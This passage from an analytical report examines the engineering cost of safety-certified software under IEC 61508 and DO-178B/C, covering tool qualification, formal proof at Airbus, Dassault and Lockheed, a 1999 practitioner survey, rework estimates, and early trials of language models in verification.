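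Linux has a long service history, but Pierce described much of it as anecdotal, and even good records may cover too few hours to avoid the cost of new evidence. He mentions a SIL 2 system in which X Windows, the software that draws the display, ran for over 90,000 hours without causing a failure. Zero failures in that time show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 90,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A SIL 2 function in continuous use must stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour, and showing that from service history alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Pierce had other grounds for accepting X Windows, since an application can protect itself against a display failure, whereas it needs help from hardware to protect itself against a failure of Linux.

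More than two decades later, exida's *ctrl os baseline assessment* (2025) found that the development process for a Linux-based system from the British company Codethink met the relevant SIL 3 requirements. Codethink's *new approach to safety* argues that existing code as large as Linux needs a different method if the work is to have "a justifiable cost and time frame". It also acknowledges exida's help as a consultant, so exida's role in the project went beyond assessing it. The assessment is evidence that a Linux supplier can satisfy an assessor at SIL 3, but it does not show what that costs.

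### Engineering hours in a plant

A process plant buys most of its safety software inside certified controllers. Its own engineers have to find the hazards, choose a SIL for each safety function, and show that the design reaches it. van Beurden and Hildenbrandt (2019), in *Going Full Life Cycle with Process Safety Data*, estimated the hours for 50 safety functions when engineers use spreadsheets:

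| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazards | 303 |
| Deciding how much protection each hazard needs, and the SIL | 537.5 |
| Writing requirements and detailed design specifications | 300 |
| Calculating whether each design reaches its SIL | 400 |
| Programming the safety logic | 250 |
| Writing proof-test procedures | 150 |
| Setting up a database of devices and tests | 300 |
| Preparing for an audit | 32 |
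| Total | 2,272.5 |

That is about 45 hours per function. At their rates of $75 to $150 an hour, the total is $170,000 to $341,000, or $3,400 to $6,800 per function. Both work for exida and made the estimate to show that its software reduces the total hours to 630, so they had a reason to put the spreadsheet figure high. Honeywell, which also promotes digital tools for this work, allows only 20 hours per function and estimates that a $10 billion plant has 2,000 safety functions.

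For 2,000 functions, the two estimates give 40,000 to 91,000 hours, or $3 million to $14 million at exida's rates, which is 0.03% to 0.14% of the cost of the plant. Even if both estimates were several times too low, the engineering hours would be a small part of that cost. The hours also include work that a careful operator would do without any standard, such as the hazard analysis.

Programming takes only five hours per function because the engineers assemble ready-made blocks on a controller. CASS (2023), a British conformity assessment scheme, warns in a template for assessors that software in a "full variability" language, meaning a general-purpose one such as C, takes much more effort. The controller's maker has already done most of that work.

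### Hardware, proof tests and the price of too high a SIL

Makers pass their costs on to the plant through higher prices. Yokogawa's *Right-Size Your Safety Instrumented Systems* says that certification, specialised manufacturing and testing make safety instruments expensive. The version published by Chemical Processing says that moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 "likely at least doubles" the cost of hardware and commissioning. Yokogawa sells safety controllers, and the wording indicates a judgement rather than a measurement. Ashley (2019), writing from the buyer's side at the chemical company W. R. Grace, agrees in *Why Choose a Race Car When Economy Will Do* that cost rises significantly with the performance required.

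A plant can sometimes reach a higher SIL by testing more often instead of buying more equipment. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault about once in 100 years and engineers test it every year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action 0.5/100 = 0.005 of the time, which is within SIL 2. If they test every four years, the figure is 0.02 and the valve reaches only SIL 1. More frequent tests take more labour and may interrupt production. The 2,272.5 hours cover writing the test procedures but not carrying out the tests.

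Another exida paper, Esparza and Hochleitner's *A brief discussion over safety costs in new enterprises*, has the best data on over-specification, drawn from two real plants. In both, the buyer needed contractors to bid a fixed price before anyone had analysed the risks, so someone had to guess the safety design. At the first plant, the guess was too low. Later analysis identified nine safety functions, and the four that needed SIL 2 all fell short. To comply, the plant had to replace the sensors and the controller, some of which contractors had already installed.

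The second plant tried to be safe by giving every function three sensors and two valves, with a controller certified to SIL 3. The analysis found 31 functions, of which 22 needed only SIL 1. The plant had overspent on protection for eight of those 22, while another eight of the 31 functions had too little protection, including the only one that needed SIL 3. The sensors had no safety certification, and Esparza and Hochleitner note that such sensors, even in triplicate, sometimes reach only SIL 1.

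Duplicate equipment also causes false trips, in which the safety system shuts down a plant that is running safely. A second shutoff valve in a pipe protects the plant if the first sticks open, but a fault that closes either valve halts production. Esparza and Hochleitner calculated that the second plant's original design would cause a false trip every 0.4 years and a design matched to the analysis would cause one every 0.5 years, a difference of half a trip a year. They put the cost of a trip at $500,000 for a refinery's catalytic cracker and $1 million a day for a complete refinery.

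At $500,000 a trip, the better design would save $250,000 a year. Based on exida's estimate of hours, analyzing all 31 functions would cost $106,000 to $211,000, so the analysis could pay for itself within a year. The second plant may have been a type where trips cost less, and both examples were chosen by a consultancy that sells such analyses. Still, the comparison suggests that lost production can cost more than the engineering work needed for compliance. Goble's *The trend toward SIL2* reported a market study in which the share of functions rated SIL 3 was falling and more were rated SIL 1 or 2, so some operators may have reached that conclusion early.

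### Disputes over what counts as compliance

A cost for "SIL 3" means little if assessors disagree about what SIL 3 requires. Fenton and Neil (1998) raised this objection to the draft standard, then numbered IEC 1508, in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*. One clause required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", but a developer could not tell how much work would satisfy it, and an assessor could give only a personal opinion. By contrast, Fenton and Neil noted, an assessor could objectively check all 28 requirements in the British safety standard for pushchairs.

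Fenton and Neil found the standard more objective than the vast majority of software standards they had reviewed, but they wanted to replace vague clauses with checkable ones. To check readability, for example, an independent reviewer with set qualifications might spend at least three hours on each module and score it from 0 to 4, with 3 as the pass mark. The score would still be subjective, but anyone could verify that the review had taken place. They had found no evidence that any existing standard was effective by their criteria, and they wanted researchers to measure the benefits and extra cost of each part of a standard separately.

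The 2010 edition partly addressed the objection. An annex to its software part grades the rigour of each technique, partly by whether the technique has objective acceptance criteria, and a guide by CASS (2023) builds on those grades. CASS also tells assessors to cite the documents that support each finding, though the assessor still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Assessors still need judgement when they have a calculated failure probability. Abrahamsen and Røed (2010) describe a system for shutting off an undersea oil well whose calculated probability of failure was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, well within the SIL 3 range. But the equipment was new, the subcontractor had little experience in those waters, and nobody was sure what fluids the well would produce. They argue that an assessor could reasonably refuse SIL 3 and require further safety measures, which would raise the cost even though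 the calculation had not changed.

The Linux assessment revived the argument on a mailing list for safety engineers. Ladkin (2025) asked what the system was supposed to be suitable for "up to SIL 3", and Jones (2025) called this and other exida reports "somewhat impenetrable". A reply in the same thread, *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, defended the flowmeter and transmitter reports that Jones had cited, because each identifies a specific device and the requirements exida certified it against.

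## How tools, models and proofs reduce the cost

Assessors also have to judge how much of the work a company can automate. Rapita Systems counts 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives as verification objectives, and much of that work is repetitive, so companies have good reason to automate it. The savings depend on certification credit, which means the authority accepts a tool's result as evidence without a person repeating the work.

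RTCA published three documents alongside DO-178C that set the terms for certification credit from tools, models and proofs. DO-330 covers tool qualification, the evidence that a company can trust a tool without checking its output. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers build an executable model of the software and often generate the code from it. DO-333 covers formal methods, which can replace some tests with mathematical proof. The FAA recognises all three in an advisory circular. Under DO-178B, the FAA expected any company proposing another method to show that the method gave the same level of assurance.

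### Qualifying a tool under DO-330

A company has to qualify a tool if the tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody checks its output. The qualification level depends on the harm that a faulty tool could do. A code generator could put an error into the aircraft, while a program that compares test results with expected values could only miss an error that was already there. Some verification tools fall in between, because the company also uses their results to skip a different activity. An example is an analysis tool that checks the code for one kind of fault and so lets the team drop some of its tests. The levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

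| Software level | Tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software | Verification tool that also justifies skipping another activity | Verification tool that could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the company documents what it needs the tool to do and tests that the tool does it in the project's working environment. It doesn't need the tool's source code, so it can qualify a purchased test checker itself. At TQL-1, the tool's developer must have worked about as rigorously as a Level A project does, with reviewed requirements, independent verification and MC/DC testing of the tool's code. A code generator is also a large program, because it must correctly translate every combination of constructs in the modelling language. IEC 61508 similarly requires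 more justification for tools that contribute to the running program than for test tools.

Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016), in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, a study for the FAA, call the cost of qualifying a code generator high and requalification after a change slow, but they give no price. An example with invented figures shows when the expense is worthwhile. Suppose qualification costs $6 million, which is what 30,000 lines of Level A software would cost at the Brazilian project's $200 a line. The company uses the generator on projects that would otherwise cost $10 million each, and spends $200,000 per project on keeping the qualification up to date. The number of projects needed to recover the cost is then:

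projects = $6,000,000 / (saving per project − $200,000)

Qualifying a code generator saves a company the cost of the extra reviews and tests it can then drop. The time saved on writing code does not count, because an unqualified generator saves that too.

| Extra saving from qualification | Amount per project | When the tool has paid for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3,000,000 | During the 3rd project |
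| 10% | $1,000,000 | During the 8th project |
| 5% | $500,000 | After the 20th project |
| 2% | $200,000 | Never |

A test checker is a much safer investment than a code generator. If it costs $50,000 to qualify and saves $150,000 of manual comparison, it pays for itself on the first project. A code generator makes more sense for a vendor with many customers or a manufacturer with many programs than for a small company with one product.

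### What a qualified code generator removes

In model-based development, the spoiler logic from the earlier example might be a diagram in which an "or" gate for wheel spin and the lever feeds an "and" gate with the weight sensor. A tool such as Simulink or SCADE can simulate the diagram and turn it into code. If the generator is unqualified, the team treats the code as though a programmer had written it. Qualification changes this in two places:

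| Activity | Unqualified generator | Qualified generator |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the requirements behind the model | Remains | Remains |
| Review of the model | Remains | Remains |
| Review of the generated source code | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Tests against the requirements, with MC/DC at Level A | Remain, on the code | Remain, but can move to the model |
| Tests of the compiled program on the flight hardware | Remain | Remain |

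The tests remain because a qualified generator guarantees only that the code does what the model does. If an engineer drew an OR gate where the AND gate belongs, the generator would produce code that extends the spoilers in flight whenever someone pulls the lever. The four MC/DC tests would expose the mistake, but somebody still has to write them and run them on the model or the code.

Esterel Technologies, which sells SCADE, claimed that automatic coding would save 20% of development cost, that qualification would save another 30% by eliminating unit testing (the testing of each small piece of code), and that a companion verification tool would bring the total to 60%. Heimdahl and colleagues trace such claims to the idea that the model is itself the requirements, which engineers have already checked by the time DO-178B applies, so code that matches the model must be correct. The researchers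 reject this reasoning because a model from which a tool can generate code is a program in another notation and needs the same testing.

Heimdahl and colleagues also doubt the industry estimate that coding takes 20% to 25% of development effort. They think it is closer to 5%, in which case even a perfect code generator would save little. Their figure is an opinion based on sparse data and conversations with manufacturers. Aviation Week's figures for Level A fall between the two estimates, with writing the software taking 9% to 17% of the effort.

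A European survey gives another reason to doubt Esterel's claimed 60% saving. Researchers in ASHLEY, an EU avionics project, sent a questionnaire to 29 partner organisations, and ten completed at least part of it. On average, they put verification and certification, including all reviews and testing, at 40% of the project budget. Esterel's 60% consists of 20 points from coding and 40 from testing. To save those 40 points, the tools would have to eliminate everything these suppliers spend on verification and certification. Ten responses are too few for a precise average, but the true share would have to be much higher for Esterel's claim to be plausible.

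The suppliers rated changing and ambiguous requirements, late discovery of defects and cost overruns as their worst software problems. A code generator does little about unclear requirements, but building the model can help. Leveson's team wrote the requirements for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, in a formal modelling language. They had no tools for analysing the model or generating code from it, but writing it still forced the people involved to settle ambiguities. Heimdahl and colleagues therefore advise companies to leave the generator unqualified and to look for savings in clearer requirements, early simulation and automatic test generation.

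A tool can search a model for inputs that satisfy MC/DC and quickly produce a complete set of tests, but those tests can be poor at finding faults. Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota compared such tests with the same number of random tests. On most of the systems the group studied, the generated tests found significantly fewer faults, although they did far better on one system with an unusual structure. MC/DC is a useful check on tests that people wrote from the requirements, but a poor guide to quality when a tool wrote the tests to satisfy it. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues avoid part of this problem by generating tests from formal low-level requirements instead of the code. The team, which included engineers from Rolls-Royce and Rapita Systems, considers the results good enough to replace manual test writing.

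### Airbus and Dassault: proof under DO-333

A formal proof covers every possible input, not just those a tester chose. For the spoilers, an engineer would write the decision as a contract, a precise statement of what the output must be for every input. A proof tool would then establish that the code meets the contract for every combination of inputs. This helps little with only three conditions, but it helps more with an expression like the tutorial's, which has 36 inputs, because the tool does not have to try the combinations one at a time.

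Structural coverage cannot be measured if no tests run, so DO-333 replaces it with four other checks, which *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes. The team must prove each requirement fully and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. It must also show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and that data flows through the code as the design intended. Finally, it must review the code for parts that serve no requirement. Some of this work is manual, so proof does not remove all the labour of coverage analysis.

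The proof covers the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program, so the team also has to show that the compiler preserved what the proof established. Military Embedded Systems notes that this takes more justification when proof replaces unit tests. One solution is CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, but this figure doesn't measure any change in engineering hours.

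Airbus has the longest record of using proof for certification credit. It began building formal techniques into its development process in 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how proof replaced unit testing for a critical application on the A380. Airbus later used proof on the A400M and A350 too. During design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts. After a programmer writes the code in C, an engineer uses a proof tool to check it against the contracts, one function at a time. Airbus still tests the integrated software, including its timing and behaviour on the hardware. DO-178B had no rules for replacing tests with proof, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept proof as an alternative method.

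Moy and Ledinot report that this "unit proof" takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks on the compiler. They say it particularly helps with maintenance, because the tool can rerun the proofs after a change, whereas engineers would have to revise the tests by hand. Heimdahl and colleagues add that there was no saving the first time a module went through the process, because writing the contracts and justifying the assumptions is expensive. Moy and Ledinot's article has five authors, including engineers from Airbus, Dassault and AdaCore, which sells proof tools, so the claim that unit proof takes less effort comes from people with a stake in the method.

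The saving of 30% to 50% often quoted for formal methods in avionics, with Airbus as the example, is not an established Airbus result. Airbus has published no financial figure, and Moy and Ledinot give no percentage for its savings. The range resembles Esterel's claims of 30% for unit testing and 50% with coding included, but those were for a qualified code generator. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017), a talk about work with Airbus, takes its title from the share of proofs a tool can complete automatically. That improvement is not a measured saving, but it could reduce costs a great deal. If a program needed 10,000 proofs, engineers would have to help with 2,000 of them at 80% automation but only 100 at 99%.

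Dassault Aviation began trying out proof in 2004 on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. It aimed to show that the software was robust, meaning that abnormal inputs could not violate any of a few hundred conditions in the model. Tracking the range of values each variable could take proved about 85% of the conditions, and automated theorem provers handled the rest.

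Doing this analysis by hand took the control engineers about a person-month per software release. Automating it also took about a person-month, after which the engineers could rerun it themselves until the algorithms changed substantially. Dassault therefore saved no time on the first release and roughly one person-month on each later one, or about nine over ten releases. At the Brazilian project's rate of 5 lines a day, writing and certifying 50,000 lines takes about 530 person-months, so each later release saves around 0.2% of the original development effort. The proof replaced human analysis here, not tests, so the figure doesn't show how much unit proof saves. An earlier paper by Ledinot and Pariente describes a more ambitious attempt to prove the safety properties of handwritten code and lists the tool improvements it would need.

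### Rockwell Collins and the C-130J: fewer errors left to test for

Proof can also save money when a company claims no certification credit for it and still runs all the usual tests. Rockwell Collins used it this way on a flight guidance system, which computes the pitch and roll commands that steer the aircraft. Engineers built a model of the part that selects the operating mode, and two of them independently translated each written requirement into logic. They then used a model checker, a tool that explores every state a model can reach, to find violations of the requirements.

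One requirement, which everyone considered uncontroversial, was that pressing the heading switch should select heading mode if it was not already selected. The model checker found two exceptions. A higher-priority event could arrive at the same moment, or the pilot could press the switch on the side of the system acting as a spare. The team rewrote the requirement to cover both and corrected many others in the same way. When the company later used the method on production software, the required tests found very few faults and little rework was needed. Heimdahl and colleagues call the savings significant but give no amount.

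They also warn that a company that automates coding and testing may lose an informal check, because experienced people notice gaps in the requirements while doing those jobs. The engineers who built the original product had handled both exceptions correctly even though the written requirement omitted them. A proof can be misleading too. Some of the Rockwell Collins properties had the form "whenever condition X holds, Y follows" and took their definition of X from the model. If a modelling error meant that X could never be true, the proof would succeed without showing anything about Y.

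Lockheed reported the largest savings, for the C-130J transport aircraft. It paid for the new avionics itself and had to satisfy both the FAA and the UK Ministry of Defence. Partway through the design, it adopted SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that removes Ada's ambiguities. Programmers add notes saying what the code is meant to do, and a tool checks the code against the notes before testing.

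The brochure *SPARK*, from the vendor Praxis Critical Systems, quotes Lockheed as saying that the most rigorous FAA testing cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) explains that the saving came from avoiding repeated tests, since each error found in testing requires a correction and another round. Amey, who also worked for Praxis, gives a simplified version of one such error. A function decided whether to ring an alarm bell in the cockpit. It set the answer to "true" for a warning and "false" for an advisory message but set nothing for a caution, so for a caution it returned whatever was in memory. Most random values count as "true", which was the right answer, so the function nearly always passed its tests. SPARK analysis found the fault in 20 minutes, after a week of testing had failed to locate it.

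If testing takes between a quarter and a half of a Level A project, an 80% cut would save 20% to 40% of the total, less the cost of the analysis. Lockheed claimed even more: four times the productivity of comparable earlier programs, and half the typical development cost of software that is not safety-critical. SPARK does not account for all of that. In a paper that Praxis Critical Systems reprinted with the brochure, a Praxis engineer and a Lockheed engineer also credit formal requirements tables, reusable templates and a design that split about 200,000 lines into many simple, independent functions. Most programs do not divide so neatly, and Chapman, another Praxis author, describes a less successful SPARK project.

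The C-130J also led to a dispute over whether the standard's tests work. According to Amey, a later analysis for the UK Ministry of Defence found potentially safety-critical errors in code that had passed Level A, and no significant difference in error rates between Level A and Level B code. If so, the extra money spent on Level A had done little to reduce errors. Dewi Daniels, who had worked on the static analysis at Lloyd's Register, objected in the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that time pressure had forced his team to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. Roderick Chapman asked whether that was true of all the code or only of the subsystems Daniels had seen. If it was true of all the code, the errors cannot be used to judge DO-178B testing.

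### The FAA's search for an alternative

The FAA commissioned the study by Heimdahl and colleagues, which ran from 2011 to 2014, to find cheaper ways of assuring software without making it less safe. The researchers reviewed standards from other fields, including space and medical systems, and found no better alternative to DO-178B. Most people they polled in the aviation and safety industries thought their company's standard was effective, and their top recommendation for streamlining the work was to get the requirements right. The researchers concluded that avionics software was expensive but relatively free from errors, and that no evidence supported radically changing how the industry applied DO-178B.

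The researchers then looked for savings within the existing process, including from Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by asking how each command in a system could be missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. Applied to a flight guidance system, STPA produced 70 recommendations for new requirements, whereas an earlier fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to its causes, had identified 23 basic causes. The researchers count this as three times as many safety issues, but recommendations and causes are not equivalent, and one of the researchers, Leveson, developed STPA. The method could save money by exposing errors before anyone writes code, but they did not measure a saving. They also found few publications with unbiased evidence that formal verification is cost-effective.

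### Language models and certification credit

Language models can now draft many of the things engineers on certified projects write by hand, including contracts, tests and trace records. The best evidence on avionics-type software comes from *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of work with the model checker of the same name. Cordeiro is the tool's lead developer. In a collaboration with Lockheed Martin, a language model helped translate written specifications into formal properties, and ESBMC checked them. On nine specifications from the company's internal benchmarks, the combination reached 46.5% accuracy, about the same as an existing NASA tool but with fewer false alarms. The survey calls this a proof of concept, and Lockheed Martin has published no cost saving from it.

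Dantas and colleagues also report that a language model paired with ESBMC repaired up to 80% of two common kinds of memory error in a collection of 50,000 C programs. Those programs were not certified avionics software, and fixing a known type of bug is easier than deciding what an aircraft should do. Newer language models may do better on both tasks.

A language model that wrote Level A code nobody checked would need qualification at TQL-1, however accurate it was, with complete requirements for its behaviour and evidence that it meets them. It is hard to see how a model could qualify when its developers cannot specify what it should produce for each input. A company can avoid the problem by leaving the model unqualified and checking everything it writes. This works well for proofs, because a qualified proof checker will reject a bad proof regardless of who wrote it. It works less well for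 contracts, because no tool can check whether a contract expresses what the requirement meant. A person has to judge that, and the Rockwell Collins engineers got it wrong more than once.

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published an approval that gives credit for a language model's unchecked output. No public measurements seem to exist of how much time language models save on tests or trace records in a certified project. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing a test and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If a model drafted the test in minutes and the draft were no harder to review, the total would fall from six hours to little more than two. But the engineer might have noticed while writing the test that the requirement was wrong.

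## The view that good engineering would cost nearly as much anyway

A careful company would write requirements, review them and test its flight software even if no standard existed. On this view, industry accepted DO-178B and DO-178C because they described what competent teams already did. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) notes that DO-178B recorded the consensus of avionics software developers in 1992. At least some of those developers were probably already using the practices they agreed on. AFuzion similarly says that Level D costs only about 15% more than good commercial software because it consists almost entirely of normal engineering.

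Early verification may also pay for itself. Correcting the spoiler requirement during a review means changing one sentence instead of repeating much of the work after the tests on the flight hardware. A company that knew this would pay for the reviews anyway to save money. Its verification spending would be high, but its assurance cost would be little more than the cost of keeping the evidence.

### What 292 practitioners said they would do

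The best test of this view is the 1999 survey by Hayhurst and colleagues. The FAA commissioned it after manufacturers complained that certification took too much time and money and that parts of it contributed little. The team consisted of a NASA researcher, two professors and two independent Designated Engineering Representatives, with no FAA or company staff, to avoid bias. Participants at a 1998 workshop raised more than 200 concerns, and the team built its questionnaire around those industry thought most important.

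Nobody had a list of everyone who worked on DO-178B software, so the team could not draw a random sample. It approached American companies through workshop attendance lists, RTCA membership lists and FAA offices. A contact at each company then registered any number of qualified colleagues. More than 70 companies registered 416 people, of whom 300 replied, and 292 replies were complete enough to use. About three-quarters of these respondents worked for suppliers of airborne equipment, and over 65% had at least ten years' experience in aviation software.

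The survey asked respondents how much each activity cost and how much time and money their companies would spend on it if DO-178B did not require it.

| Activity | Called the cost substantial | Would do the same or almost as much unrequired | Called it extremely or somewhat valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% | 57% to 79%, depending on the objective |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% | 87% |
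| Independence | 47%, plus 1% nearly prohibitive | 58.5% | 82% |
| Tool qualification | 36%, plus 4% prohibitive | Less than 37% | No figure |
| MC/DC | 67.5%, plus 7% nearly prohibitive | About 24% | 47.5% |

Only respondents with Level A experience, about 60% of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC, the Level A coverage criterion. About half answered the questions on tool qualification.

An expensive activity adds little to the cost of assurance if the company would do it anyway. Traceability is the clearest example, since most respondents found it costly and two-thirds would keep all or nearly all of it. By contrast, 74.5% of the Level A respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or worse, and 71% expected their company to do substantially less of it, or none, without the requirement. At least 45% must therefore have given both answers. Most respondents would also cut tool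 qualification, but 60% called its cost small or negligible, so cutting it would save less.

MC/DC therefore accounts for most of the assurance cost among the activities in the table. This agrees with the Rockwell Collins chart, which shows a Level A line costing 1.7 to 2.7 times as much as a Level B line. AFuzion, however, calls the difference between Levels A and B minor. It says the largest increase is from Level D to Level C, which it estimates takes 35% more effort, partly because companies must test the low-level requirements at Level C. The survey can't resolve this disagreement because it did not cover what those tests cost or whether companies would run them anyway.

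Some of the cost has nothing to do with engineering. Forty percent of respondents said they produced at least some documents solely for certification, not counting three that every project must submit. More than half had updated documents near the end of a project with changes that affected neither safety nor maintenance, and these updates delayed approval in 61% of those cases. But many complaints about paperwork rested on a misunderstanding of the rules, and two-thirds of respondents did not think the documentation requirements were excessive.

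Inconsistent FAA decisions also cost money. Of 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one FAA certification office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance from different offices in the previous three years. Of those 39, 61% reported major additional costs. Even a company with good engineers would not choose to bear these costs.

### How far to trust the answers

The respondents were predicting what their companies would do, and they faced no consequences if they were wrong. Many also had a stake in the answer, since people who do certification work for a living are likely to think it worth doing. Of the 292 respondents, 194 had experience as a liaison with the certification authority, and 56 were Designated Engineering Representatives. Among those with extensive experience of managing projects, who had to answer for budgets, 36% were dissatisfied with the FAA's software approval process,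 compared with 27% of those with extensive software engineering experience.

Some respondents contradicted themselves. Of those asked, 23% said they used traceability only for certification, but all except two of them also said they used it to check that tests covered the requirements, choose tests to repeat after a change, or work out what a change would affect. Answers about a hypothetical company without DO-178B are unlikely to be more reliable than answers about the respondents' current work.

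The standards had also helped form the respondents' idea of good engineering. About 73% had worked under DO-178A, the version before DO-178B. A team that has used independent reviews for ten years may keep them after the rule disappears, but that does not show it would have started them without the rule. The survey is therefore a better measure of the cost of continuing to comply than of the cost of adopting the standard, and it left out companies that had never tried to comply.

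The figures are also old. Several respondents said that MC/DC became cheaper once they had tools to support it, and such tools have had more than 25 years to improve. The share who would call its cost substantial today may be lower than 67.5%.

The survey also shows that a company may drop an activity even though it finds errors. Among the Level A respondents, 12% had never found an error through MC/DC that other testing had missed, 59% had done so rarely, 25% occasionally and 4% frequently. Of the 116 who had found such errors, 21 said at least one was safety-critical, 77 said none was, and 18 did not know or declined to answer. The question used the weaker term "safety-related", and several of the 21 may have had the same error in mind. Even so, the answers contradict the common complaint that MC/DC never finds anything that matters. One respondent wrote that the errors MC/DC caught were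 rare but the hardest to find.

Almost half of the Level A respondents considered MC/DC valuable, but only a quarter expected their company to keep doing all or nearly all of it. At least 18% therefore valued it but still expected a cut. There was a similar gap for tool qualification. While qualifying a verification tool, 57% of those with experience of the process had found an error in the tool, yet over 63% expected their company to do far less qualification or none if it could. In both cases, the standard seems to have made companies pay for checks that their engineers thought useful but their managers would not have funded.

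### Whether early verification pays for itself

The most often quoted figures on rework in aviation come from System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI), a programme whose members included Boeing, Airbus, Rockwell Collins and the FAA. AVSI, the research consortium that ran it, puts the programme's total value at about $8.4 million. SAVI aimed to combine suppliers' models of their parts of an aircraft and find conflicts before anyone built them. In one demonstration, the combined model showed that a slow task in one subsystem added 100 milliseconds to the delay between the pilot moving the stick and the control surface responding. Engineers would otherwise have discovered this only when testing the complete system.

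Feiler, Wrage and Hansson (2010), in *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, report that 70% of faults enter early in development and that 80% of those go unnoticed until integration testing or later, when a repair costs at least 16 times as much. They estimate the savings for an aircraft with 27 million lines of code, which COCOMO II prices at $9,176 million. Their results match a simple product:

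saving = development cost × share spent on rework × share of rework caused by requirements errors × share of those errors caught early

| Case | Calculation | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| High | $9,176 million × 0.50 × 0.79 × 0.66 | $2,391 million, or 26% |
| Low | $9,176 million × 0.30 × 0.79 × 0.33 | $717 million, or 8% |

The shares of rework are assumptions, the pattern of faults comes from general software sources published between 1981 and 2004, and none of the inputs was measured on the aircraft in question. Hansson, Helton and Feiler (2020) call their inputs conservative in *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative*, but the 26% saving they describe as nominal uses the higher value for both rework and early detection.

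Later statements from the same institute, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), do not narrow the range. In an episode of SEI Podcasts (2018), Feiler said that fixing a defect at system integration costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the start. According to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2018), software rework after unit testing accounts for about half the total cost of developing a system. Finding errors early almost certainly saves money, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

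They also suggest that compliance had not removed the problem. The companies behind SAVI had been working to DO-178B for well over a decade, and they still thought rework serious enough to pay for a new way of preventing it. In the 1999 survey, 28% of respondents had worked on a system with DO-178B software in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an Airworthiness Directive, an FAA order to correct a safety problem. Of the 146 causes they named, 69 were in the requirements and had been missed in requirements reviews, 32 were in the design and 35 were in the code.

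AFuzion, like its co-founder Hilderman, puts the added cost of the standard at a moderate 20% to 40% for DO-178B, and 25% to 40% of the initial cost of software engineering for DO-178C. These ranges are hard to reconcile with its figures for individual levels. If Level D costs 15% more than commercial software and Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D, Level C costs about 55% more than commercial software, which is above both ranges.

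Suppose an ordinary project costs $10 million, half of it for rework, and the standard adds $2 million to $4 million. To break even during development, early verification would have to eliminate 40% to 80% of the rework. If the true surcharge is the 100% or more that Rockwell Collins reported, eliminating all the rework would not be enough. AFuzion's surcharge of 20% to 40% may already account for the rework saved, but then the standard still raises costs by that much. AFuzion expects companies to recover this extra cost later through reuse and fewer faulty products. It claims that products developed under DO-178 have 80% to 90% fewer returns, but gives no data.

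Wong, Demel and colleagues are more optimistic in *Safe Software* (2011). They reviewed five safety standards, including DO-178B, and several safety-critical projects, some with large overruns and some with reasonable costs. They argue that companies with mature processes and suitable tools can develop safe software without necessarily paying more. The successful projects show that this is possible, but not that it is typical, and developing mature processes also costs money. By contrast, the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that projects that deliver highly dependable software often do so at exorbitant cost.

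### Whether the standard produces the safety

People who defend DO-178B as ordinary good practice often also credit it with aviation's safety record, but the two claims are in tension. If competent teams would have done the same work anyway, the standard cost them little but also made their software little safer. It could have made their software much safer only by changing what they did, which would have cost money. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports that some participants at a 2014 workshop took the first position and thought the best teams would go on building acceptably safe software without the standards.

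Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to a software failure. In most of the incidents he knew of, the software had correctly followed a requirement that was unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 largely fit this pattern, since the flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data, as its requirements allowed. DO-178B appears to succeed at the narrower goal of making software match its requirements.

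Other causes could explain the same record. Rushby, whom Daniels quotes, thinks the standard works but suggests that safety culture, experience and conservatism may also contribute. Daniels adds that pilots may have rescued more flights from failing automation than people suppose. When an air data unit failed on a Boeing 777, for example, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Among surveyed practitioners who had never worked on a system with a serious software-related error, only 37% thought that DO-178B had made a major contribution to the absence of errors.

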